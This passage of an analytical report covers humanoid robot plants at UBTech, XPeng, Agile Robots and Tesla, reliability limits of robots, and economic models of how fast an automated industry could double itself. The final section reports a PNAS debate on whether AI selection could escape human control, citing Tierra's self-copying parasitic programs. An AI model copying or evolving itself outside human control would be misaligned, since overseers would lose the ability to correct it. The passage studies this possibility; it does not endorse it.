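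Speed and endurance matter too. DoNews' *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026) lists what robots still have to demonstrate before customers can rely on them, including how long they run without a fault and how often a person has to take over. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the company had held back from large-scale deployment because robots could not yet match people's efficiency across a wide range of tasks.

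### Four plants

Companies and journalists have described several new plants as places where robots build robots. The phrase covers very different amounts of work.

| Plant | Work by robots and other machines | Work by people | Output so far | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBTech, Liuzhou | Humanoids unstack, load and carry materials; arms help with assembly | Material handling alongside the robots, and probably part of final assembly | Opened in September 2026; no output reported | 10,000 a year |
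| XPeng, IRON line | Factory equipment carries out more than 80% of core processes | The other processes | Mass production due from January 2027 | One robot every 2.5 minutes |
| Agile Robots, Munich | Robots assemble parts of other robots | Hands and final assembly | Aims to ship thousands of units in 2026 | Not reported |
| Tesla, Fremont | An assembly line that managers want to automate | Staff moved from car production | Several hundred a week in August 2026 | 1 million a year |

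UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoids, opened its Liuzhou plant on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the company's own Cruzr robots work with human staff to unstack boxes and to load and move materials. 张 and 刘 report in *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (2026) that the robots can cope with a box that has shifted or a stack of an unexpected shape. If so, they can do something that the arm in the Autonomous Robot Evolution project could not.

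Machines other than humanoids do most of the automated work in final assembly, including robot arms, driverless carts, rotating workstands and power-assist manipulators. These manipulators typically take the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it, so people probably still do some of the fitting. Each robot the plant builds has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant would have to tighten more than three screws a second. It uses a dedicated system that supplies the screws, sets the torque and records the results.

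The ten-minute figure is the line's design pace, not its measured output, 张 and 刘 explain. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, and the new line could in theory build that many in 20 shifts. Testing takes longer than assembly. Each robot is tested for more than four hours, Kanchwala reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026), so at full pace the plant would have to test at least 24 robots at once.

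XPeng started the production line for its IRON humanoid robot on 8 September, when the first robot walked off it. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's statement that more than 80% of the core manufacturing processes are automated. Because that figure is a share of processes, people could still do most of the work. For example, if machines did eight of ten processes in two minutes each and people spent half an hour on each of the other two, the line would be 80% automated, but people would do 79% of the work by time.

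The XPeng reports also describe an automated production line but don't mention IRONs working on it. XPeng plans to send its first IRONs to its shops and industrial parks to greet customers, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. This work would give the robots useful practice but would not help make more of them.

At full capacity, the line should finish a robot every two and a half minutes, according to *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reports that XPeng has set the start of production for January 2027, slightly later than the end-of-2026 target it gave in September. 宋 (2026), in *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产*, found no public figure for orders from outside the company. 宋 also warns against treating mass production, robots coming off the line and shipments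 as the same measure.

Agile Robots uses robots to assemble robots in Munich. People still do the trickiest work, such as the hands and final assembly, Koetsier reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026). The company has installed more than 20,000 automation systems in other firms' factories. It hopes to ship thousands of units this year, which may include robot arms as well as its Agile ONE humanoid.

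Tesla is the only one of the four with a reported production rate for humanoids. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that output at Fremont, California, rose from a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Tesla's managers want a continuous automated line making more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually about 20,000. To staff the programme, Tesla moved workers and engineers from Model S and X production and dozens more from the Model Y.

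The eventual target is almost the same as the line's stated capacity of 1 million robots a year, or about 19,200 a week. August's output was roughly 2–5% of that. In October, Elon Musk still called it "early production" and said that reaching the full rate would probably take a year or longer (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla's quarterly update gave no production target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*). A second plant in Texas, with a planned capacity of 10 million a year, was still a steel frame in September (Zhou, 2026, *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*).

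Most of the Optimus robots built so far do no production work. Tesla uses them for testing, training and data collection, and Lambert reports that those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks under supervision in tightly controlled areas. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

These plants would probably lose little output without their humanoids. At Liuzhou, people, driverless carts or forklifts could carry the boxes instead. Without people, Agile Robots could not finish a robot, and the other three plants would probably stop too. Humanoids therefore contribute little so far to making more humanoids, even where they work on the production floor, and far less than the conventional machines beside them.

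### Why physical work trails knowledge work

Office work leaves records such as reports, code and spreadsheets, and language models have trained on trillions of words of such material. But nobody routinely records how hard an assembly worker presses on a connector, so robot companies have to create much of their data. They often use teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot while it stores its camera images and movements. One operator would need about five working years to collect XPeng's 10,000 hours this way. As a rough comparison, someone reading for 10,000 hours at 250 words a minute would read 150 million words, a tiny fraction of what a large language model trains on.

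XPeng hoped to benefit from its experience with self-driving cars, but its chairman, He Xiaopeng, says the transfer is limited. 宋 quotes him as saying that a car has at most three or four degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, while a robot has 76. Contact is probably a bigger difference. A car has to avoid touching anything except the road, whereas a robot plugging in a cable has to touch the plug, the cable and the socket, and an error of half a millimetre can jam the connector. The result also depends on friction and bending, which simulators still model poorly.

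Contact also wears out the hardware. Fragile hands and misaligned parts are among the main problems on Tesla's line. 第一财经 reported in a July headline that some robot hands break after 50 uses. At one grasp a minute, such a hand would last less than an hour. Better control software could reduce the strain on the hand but could not make a weak tendon or gear reliable.

Trials are slow, and measuring rare errors takes many of them. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in n attempts takes about 3n attempts without a failure.

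| Target failure rate per screw | Error-free trials needed | Time for one robot at one trial a minute | Robots with at least one bad screw, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours | 86 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 21 days | 18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 208 days | 2 |

The last column assumes 2,000 screws per robot, as at UBTech, and no repairs. Testing many robots in parallel would shorten the wait.

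A robot's mistakes are also more serious than a software agent's. An AI agent that writes a bad report can delete it and try again, and the Remote Labor Index scores only the finished work. A robot that strips a thread has ruined a part and perhaps delayed everything behind it on the line, and one that swings an arm at the wrong moment can injure someone. It makes sense that the first factory jobs for humanoids involve handling boxes, since a failed attempt usually wastes only a few seconds.

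China alone produced 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, according to official figures that Kanchwala cites. Industrial robots are fast and reliable when every part arrives in the right place, because engineers have removed most of the variety from the job. They do worse at work where that variety remains.

### Signs that the gap is closing

Learned control is the main reason to expect progress. A conventional robot arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed, so it can fail when a part is out of place. A learned controller turns camera images directly into movements and can adjust to the part's position. UBTech's box-handling robots appear to do this in a working factory, though the company has not shown how often people have to help. XPeng's figure had jumped to 55% from a lower one, according to the analysts' notes that 中财网 cites.

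The shortage of data may also ease as companies build more robots. A thousand robots that each worked ten hours a day would record 10,000 hours of experience daily, as much as XPeng used to train its robots' hands. At its August rate, Tesla would take only weeks to build that many. Companies can therefore use robots to collect data before anyone buys them. XPeng similarly plans to put IRONs in its own shops, where it can collect data and correct faults without disappointing a customer.

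The usefulness of such data depends on what the robots do. A robot would learn little about fitting a wrist joint from ten thousand hours of greeting visitors, and ten thousand hours of lifting the same box would mostly repeat the first hundred. A fleet also needs people to steer the robots or label their failures until the robots can do useful work on their own.

Simulation can give robots experience that no fleet could collect, and it already works well for teaching them to walk, including the legged metamachines. Teaching them to use their hands this way is harder because small errors in simulated contact can completely change the result. XPeng has upgraded X-World, a learned model that generates virtual surroundings for its AI to interact with. According to 中财网, X-World can construct virtual cities, which are more clearly useful for learning to drive than for learning to plug in cables.

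Plants could also reduce the need for dexterity by making robots that are easier to assemble. A design with 300 identical screws would suit automation much better than one with 2,000 screws of 50 kinds, and parts that snap together might need no screws at all. AI systems are already good at searching through designs, so they could make up for some of their weakness at building machines by finding designs that are easier to build. They would have to score designs partly on assembly time and error rates, which the simulated searches in earlier sections left out.

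Forecasts for general-purpose robots are very uncertain. Wang expects a breakthrough within two to ten years that could let robots handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. The Remote Labor Index shows that a score can rise from almost nothing to more than 40% in just over a year, so the weakness of today's robots is not strong evidence that they will stay weak. But factories need failure rates far below 60%, and robots have to demonstrate them in physical trials. Progress will probably come first in box handling and inspection, and last in work on hands and cables.

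### Assembling robots and making their parts

Even a plant where robots did all the assembly would depend on finished parts from elsewhere.

- **UBTech.** Robots unload and move incoming materials for a line that assembles and tests robots. The software that runs the plant comes partly from Siemens.
- **XPeng.** 宋 says carmakers can draw on suppliers that already know precision manufacturing and can deliver in bulk.
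- **Agile Robots.** Koetsier credits the company with combining German engineering with the speed of Chinese supply chains.
- **Tesla.** Its suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at higher volumes, and the company has been looking at Chinese ones.

None of these reports lists every bought part, but they describe assembling robots, not making motors or chips. If each of IRON's 76 degrees of freedom has its own motor, a line that finishes a robot every two and a half minutes will use about 30 motors a minute. The magnets and gears for those motors come from the concentrated supply chains described in the previous section, and IRON's main processors come from a chip factory.

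Suppose assembly accounts for a tenth of a robot's cost and bought parts for the rest. If robots did all the assembly, closure by cost would be 10%. By the earlier formula, each $1 of bought parts would then support about $1.11 of finished robots. Raising that to $10 would require 90% closure, so the system would have to make most of the motors, gears and electronics as well. The plant would also need ways to replace its arms, screwdriving equipment and test rigs, as well as the machine tools that made them.

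Automating assembly would still matter, because it would remove one need for human labour and might make robots cheap enough to use in the factories that supply their parts. A robot that could fit a wrist joint reliably could probably also load a lathe or wind a coil. But robots would have to do such jobs in hundreds of supplier factories before the whole supply chain could run without people.

### Whether robots change the design they build

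In all four plants, robots and people build a design that human engineers have chosen. None of the companies reports letting the robots on the line alter it. XPeng's engineers have changed IRON considerably since the previous version, raising its degrees of freedom from 62 to 82 according to 中财网, or to 76 according to XPeng's chairman. People propose and choose these changes. XPeng showed the two versions at consecutive annual technology events, so the generation time is roughly a year.

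Factory quality control works against evolution in one respect, because it aims to make every copy of a model the same. UBTech gives each robot a serial number and records its parts, assembly settings and test results. Engineers use such records to find and remove differences between robots. A search for better hardware would use them to find out which differences helped, then build more robots with those differences. UBTech already has much of the measuring equipment such a search would need.

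Automation can also make design changes more expensive. According to DoNews, robot companies had little reason to build highly automated lines while their designs were changing quickly, because they might have had to keep rebuilding the equipment. UBTech's movable workstands and mixed production of different models should make changes easier. A new bracket might need only a new file and a few adjustments, but a new type of motor would still need new tooling at a supplier.

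At a robot conference in August, the day after Unitree's stock-market debut, Wang described a "self-evolving physical AI robot" system, using "evolving" in a different sense. Unitree is still developing the system, which would work in a loop.

1. AI models search research papers for methods.
2. They write code to control the robot.
3. They test the code in simulation.
4. They run it on a physical robot.
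5. AI systems and human engineers assess the results and feed them back into the loop.

陈 (2026), in *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲*, describes the same loop and Wang's hope that robot development will gradually depend less on people. Each step concerns the controller. The loop could improve how a robot climbs stairs or holds a cup, but no step changes the length of a leg, the power of a motor or the number of fingers. Unitree is automating improvements in learned behaviour, while its engineers still design the body.

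Press accounts have made the system sound more independent than that. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that the robots will improve "without any input from human engineers", whereas China Daily describes engineers helping to judge the results. TechRadar may be describing a long-term aim and China Daily the present plan. Either way, Unitree's robots don't build their successors. The only job China Daily mentions them doing in the company's own factories is simple testing.

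Improving controllers is easier to automate than improving bodies, because a robot can receive new code in minutes and pass the same code to thousands of others. For Unitree's loop to include hardware, the AI would have to edit the robot's design files, and a factory would have to build the variants. The tests would then need to compare whole robots, not only their code. Companies already have versions of all these steps, but people still connect them.

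## Economic estimates of how fast automated industry could copy itself

A humanoid robot that assembled another humanoid would still depend on other factories for the motors, magnets and chips, so estimates of how fast machines could multiply treat a whole industry as the unit that copies itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes a set of factories whose machines make parts for other machines, until the set as a whole can produce everything in it. A mine or a motor plant could not reproduce alone, just as von Neumann's constructor could not reproduce without the copier and the controller.

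A unit this large avoids most of the closure problem, since a big industrial country already makes most kinds of equipment it uses. But everything in the unit has to double, including power stations and chip plants, so the speed of copying depends on much more than the price of a robot.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar define an "industrial explosion" as a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They divide it into three stages.

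| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, following instructions from AI | A one-time increase in output of about ten times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | At first, about a year per doubling |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build on an atomic scale | Eventually, perhaps days or weeks per doubling |

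In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while an AI advises them and coordinates whole projects. The tenfold figure is the product of three rough guesses: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who switch to manual jobs. It is probably too high, because machines limit output too, not just workers. For example, a furnace that already runs day and night can't produce ten times as much, however well its operators work.

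The second stage matters most here because it is the first in which machines could copy themselves without people. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Two quick calculations

In their first calculation, Davidson and Hadshar divide the value of a factory's equipment and buildings by the value it adds in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of new equipment annually could in principle pay for a second factory in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, they cite US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures of "$5.4bn" of physical capital and "$2.6bn" of value added.

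Those figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, puts the fixed assets of hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion in 2022. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the units cancel:

$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year ≈ 2.1 years.

This is how long manufacturing would take to produce its own value in new capital at a constant pace. If the new capital immediately began producing more capital, the stock would double in about 17 months. Other simplifications make the estimate too optimistic. Much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, and the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturers.

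Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate for the higher cost of building factories quickly and for the work people now do, which is counted in the value added and which robots would have to take over. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of that labour, and think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate of a year or less therefore depends at least as much on the assumed productivity gain as on the official data.

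The second calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night would do three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that again because an AI could direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves. The robot would therefore do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in

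$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 5 months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches nearly the same estimate using a $50,000 salary and a fivefold gain. It notes that robots could multiply faster than they pay for themselves, because outside investors would also buy them.

But doubling the stock of robots would take longer than the payback time, because a robot's price includes only a small charge for its factory, which may spread its construction cost over ten years. If the stock doubled every year, each year's new robots would need new factories, and the charge would be ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, when they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become small at a doubling time of about two years. They then halve that estimate because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose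 pay is part of a robot's price.

They put less weight on this second method and describe the whole note as rough. The main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, but only by drawing workers and materials from a much larger economy, which a self-copying industry could not do for long.

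### Binder's input-output method

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces these averages with data on individual industries. It uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017.

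Other government tables record the machines and buildings that each industry owns. With the tables together, one can calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output and needed no human workers. The calculation comes from von Neumann, who studied both self-copying economies and self-copying machines.

In its simplest form, the model is

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx.

- **x** is the list of industries' annual outputs.
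- **A** gives the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the electricity in a ton of aluminium.
- **B** gives the capital that each industry must own per unit of annual output, such as smelters and buildings.
- **d** is depreciation, the fraction of capital that wears out each year.
- **g** is the growth rate.

In the equation, industries consume some of their output as inputs, and the rest replaces worn-out capital or adds new capital. The unknowns are g and the proportions in x, because only one mix of industries can grow at the maximum rate without running short of anything. If the capital stock grows continuously at rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about 0.69 / g.

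Suppose an economy has only two industries, materials (including energy) and machines (including robots and buildings). These numbers are invented and are in dollars.

| Needed per $1 of annual output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Machine parts used up | 0 | 0.20 |
| Machines owned | 1.40 | 0.30 |

The first two rows are A, and the third is the only non-zero row of B. Machines wear out at 10% a year. If the machine industry produces $100 a year, it uses $40 of materials. The materials industry must supply that $40 plus the 20% of its output that it uses itself, so its output is m = 0.2m + 40, or $50.

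The economy then has 1.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = $100 of machines. Of the $100 of new machine output, $20 goes into the machine industry as parts and $10 replaces worn-out machines, which leaves $70 to add to the stock. So g is 70 / 100 = 0.7 per year, and the economy doubles in 0.69 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year.

A robot can pay for itself much faster than an economy doubles. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. But robots might be only $5 of the $100 stock in the example above, and the other $95 would have to double too. If robots cost ten times as much, the same output would require a stock of $145, and the doubling time would rise from 12 months to about 18.

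### What the American data give

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives Binder's full calculation, which uses 398 of the industries and adds two more, one for robots and one for computing. The growth rates below include his estimates for the first three cases, which he repeats in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. "Emergency" use is a benchmark for how much more existing plants could produce if their owners ran them as hard as possible in a crisis.

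| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as today | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, plants run as today | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with emergency use of plants | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

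Binder's August article rounds the main result to a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. The tables for other rich countries give similar rates, which makes an error specific to the American data less likely.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because there is no use for so many machines. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. A second car factory is worth little without workers to staff it. If machines could do the work, industry could build the workforce for each new factory too.

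Labour costs hardly matter at Binder's central estimates. If robots and chips cost ten times as much, however, his technical calculation gives a doubling time of just over two years with plants run as they are today, compared with 15 months at his central estimate. His statement that such an increase would make no significant difference is therefore too strong.

Raw materials would slow growth somewhat, but mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have a small effect. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

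Binder's estimate is weaker where it relies on averages. QuantEcon's textbook treatment, *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, requires that every good come from at least one process, which amounts to complete closure. Binder meets this condition by grouping millions of products into industries and leaving out trade. A group can look self-sufficient even if the country imports an essential item within it, such as a lithography machine from ASML. The capital data are coarser still, covering about 70 industries, so a chip plant gets the average capital requirement of a broader group of manufacturers. The result is more reliable for steel and machinery than for advanced chips.

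### The assumption that AI can do all the work

Every estimate so far begins at the point when AI can do all the work, both physical and mental. Binder states this assumption openly, and wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that point and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

He gives two reasons that robots would follow. First, an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could also operate a machine. Second, the machines are good enough, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and later used them to perform surgery. These examples show that a skilled controller can make up for clumsy hardware, but not that the hardware would be fast or durable enough for a production line. Some humanoid hands still break after a few dozen uses.

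That weakness only partly undermines the model's forecast of fast growth. A robot that did a tenth as much work as Binder expects would be equivalent to one costing ten times as much, and the economy would still double in roughly two years. The forecast also holds under some uncertainty about computing. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. He accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher would slow growth severely, though he expects them to fall quickly. The estimates depend much more on whether robots can do every necessary job at all.

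Nobody knows how long physical work will lag behind mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates a mental task after about 12 years and a physical task after 92. The 80-year gap comes from assuming that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years. The example shows that physical work could hold back growth for a long time, but it isn't a forecast.

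*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by letting automation spread as the economy accumulates data and capital. More production yields more data, which lets machines take over more tasks. Under some conditions, the economy becomes fully automated within a finite time. This mechanism fits the robot makers' plan to collect training data from their fleets, but it works only if data from easy jobs helps with hard ones.

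These models estimate what would follow from full automation, not whether or when it will happen. A comment in an EA Forum post sharing Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, makes the same criticism, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

### If some tasks resist automation

Industry might never be fully automated, because machines might remain unable to do a few jobs. Binder replies that workers freed from the other jobs could do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and halving that share would double the limit.

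| Share of work that still needs people | Maximum growth with the same workforce | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

Binder expects AI developers to automate the last tasks before the economy reaches such a limit. His reply is convincing for general assembly or repair, which millions of people could learn. It is less convincing if the remaining tasks need rare skills, such as polishing the mirrors for a lithography machine, which a former accountant would need years to learn. It also applies poorly to today's economy, in which people still do far more than 5% of physical work.

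### The initial build-out

An economy with the right mix of industries could double in a year, but no economy has that mix now. The United States produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how fast the country could change its mix if robots could do all the work from the first day. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because everything requires energy and energy supply is slow to expand.

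| Assumptions | Years to 2 times today's energy | Years to 4 times | Years to 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency use of plants | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Emergency use, half-year delays, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 | Not given |

The first two cases hold consumption at its present level. In all three, the second doubling takes much less time than the first because by then the economy has built more of the industries that make capital. In the second case, the number of robots would pass 20 million in about four years. Converting existing buildings and machines would save only a few months, since much of today's capital is housing and other property that is not useful for making machines.

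The calculation assumes a planner who always makes the best investment. Real investors would make mistakes and bid against each other for the same machine tools, and Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. But industry may have automated a good deal before AI can do everything, which would shorten the transition.

Construction delays also reduce the long-run growth rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains the effect with a single industry that would grow at rate r if new capital worked immediately. With a delay of τ years, the equation becomes

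g = r × e^(−gτ).

The final factor is needed because capital entering service today comes from the economy of τ years ago, which was smaller. With r = 0.8, the equation gives these results.

| Delay before new capital works | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 35 months |

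If all capital took five years to build, as a new chip factory typically does, the economy would still double in just under three years, as long as it kept starting many new factories before the earlier ones were finished. Improving the equipment helps less when delays are long. Doubling r to 1.6 would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a five-year delay the doubling time would fall only from 35 months to 26.

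Most capital takes less time to build than a chip factory. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish ordinary factories in three to six months. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital needed, and that an economy can compensate for slow construction by building more plants at once. But he acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and that the way he grouped industries could hide such a bottleneck. The 2026 memory shortage supports the readers' concern.

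### Regulation and slow organisations

Governments might forbid or restrict automated factories, but Binder thinks regulation would slow them, not stop them, because a country that allowed them would soon become richer and better armed than one that didn't. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

This is a strong argument against a permanent ban by one country acting alone, but a weaker one against restrictions on things that few countries can make. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, yet it would need advanced chips, and export controls have already left China with far less AI computing than it wants. Some of his faster estimates, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, also leave out all the time companies now spend on permits and other regulatory steps.

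Organisations may be slow to change even where the law allows it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) accepts that AI will be transformative but expects human and organisational change to determine the pace more than AI's capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, even though the motors worked well much earlier.

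Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because employers could hire them without first redesigning their businesses.

Binder's reply is most convincing for new companies, which could design their plants for machines from the start and have no established practices to change. Even those companies would need land, power connections, lenders and customers, all of which depend on other organisations. If each round of building had to wait for their approval, the delay would recur with every doubling instead of only once at the start. Binder's model could include this delay as a longer τ. Judging by the table above, growth would then slow considerably but remain far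 faster than today's.

### Copying without evolution

Binder's main result does not depend on evolution or new technology. The numbers in A and B stay fixed, so the thousandth steel mill works just like the first. A fully automated industry could therefore double every year for a decade without improving its machines.

Improvements would appear in the model as smaller values in A, B or d. In the two-industry example, machines that did the same work with 10% less capital would cut the doubling time from 12 months to about 10.5. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* looks for savings like this that require no new inventions. Automated plants would not need offices or driver's cabs. They could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because the economy would grow so fast that a machine built to last 30 years would be a negligible part of it for most of that time.

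Older production methods could help for a similar reason. An American steel mill of 1947 used more workers and less machinery per ton than one of 2017, which would be an advantage once robots made labour cheap. For each comparable product, Binder had a program choose the cheapest method from five past years. The program selects among existing methods and introduces no new variation. Together, all the savings give a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is unsure how well several of them would work in practice.

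Learning from production could speed up growth further. An experience curve describes how a product's cost falls as its makers produce more of it. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
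| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy industries | 2–10 |

If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same industry could build them twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year and the cost halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take 36 months, the next three 18 and the next three 9. Industry would then grow 512-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine years it would take if costs didn't fall.

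Such a curve can't continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar extended theirs until robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and their most aggressive case gave a doubling time of less than a second. They instead base their upper limit on how fast living things multiply: fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Their robot figure is also weak, because ARK Invest did not publish the raw data. If one essential product had a much slower curve than the others, it could slow them all down.

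### Three feedback loops

Better machines could also come from better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve itself and estimates the chance that each would keep accelerating once it was fully automated.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Designs better training methods and other software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
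| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort more than doubles the result. Production is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. In research, twice as much effort may produce less than twice as much progress because the easy discoveries come first. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss this contrast in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

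The loops would probably start in the order shown. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have the data and tests they need to automate it. Chip research requires physical experiments and knowledge that specialists often pass on in person. Chip production also requires capable robots.

The software loop doesn't change the hardware. The chip technology loop improves the design and the production loop makes more copies, so machines would need both loops to evolve their own chips on a large scale. Software could change many times before new hardware is ready. Six three-month rounds of training fit into the 18 months it takes to design, make and test a chip like Jalapeño, and 20 fit into the five years a new chip factory takes to reach volume production.

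## Arguments from evolutionary biology about whether selection would take hold

Even if an industry designed and copied its own machines, people could still choose every machine it made. In 2026, two biologists, an AI researcher and a philosopher debated in the journal PNAS whether selection might escape human control. They wrote mostly about software, which is much easier to copy than hardware, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to chips, robots and factories.

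### The case for uncontrolled evolution

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller and colleagues argue that AI models increasingly meet the conditions for evolution. Developers copy a model, retrain it for a new task, merge it with others and build the next version on whichever works best.

AI could also evolve faster than organisms. Models can pass on what they learn, and *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes how they can also borrow finished parts. An adapter, a small file that changes a model's behaviour, can carry a skill from one model to another, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages. A language model can also search public code for a function it needs, rather than relying on a random change to produce it. A robot's design file could likewise include a proven gripper design from another robot,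 although someone would still have to make the gripper.

The outcome depends on whether AI evolves by breeding or by ecological selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. The best-known evidence about ecological selection comes from Tierra, a digital world Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, where self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and exploited nearby programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Nobody had written a scoring rule that rewarded any of this. Tierra is good evidence about what selection does to programs that already copy themselves, but it doesn't show how likely AI systems are to start copying themselves outside human control.

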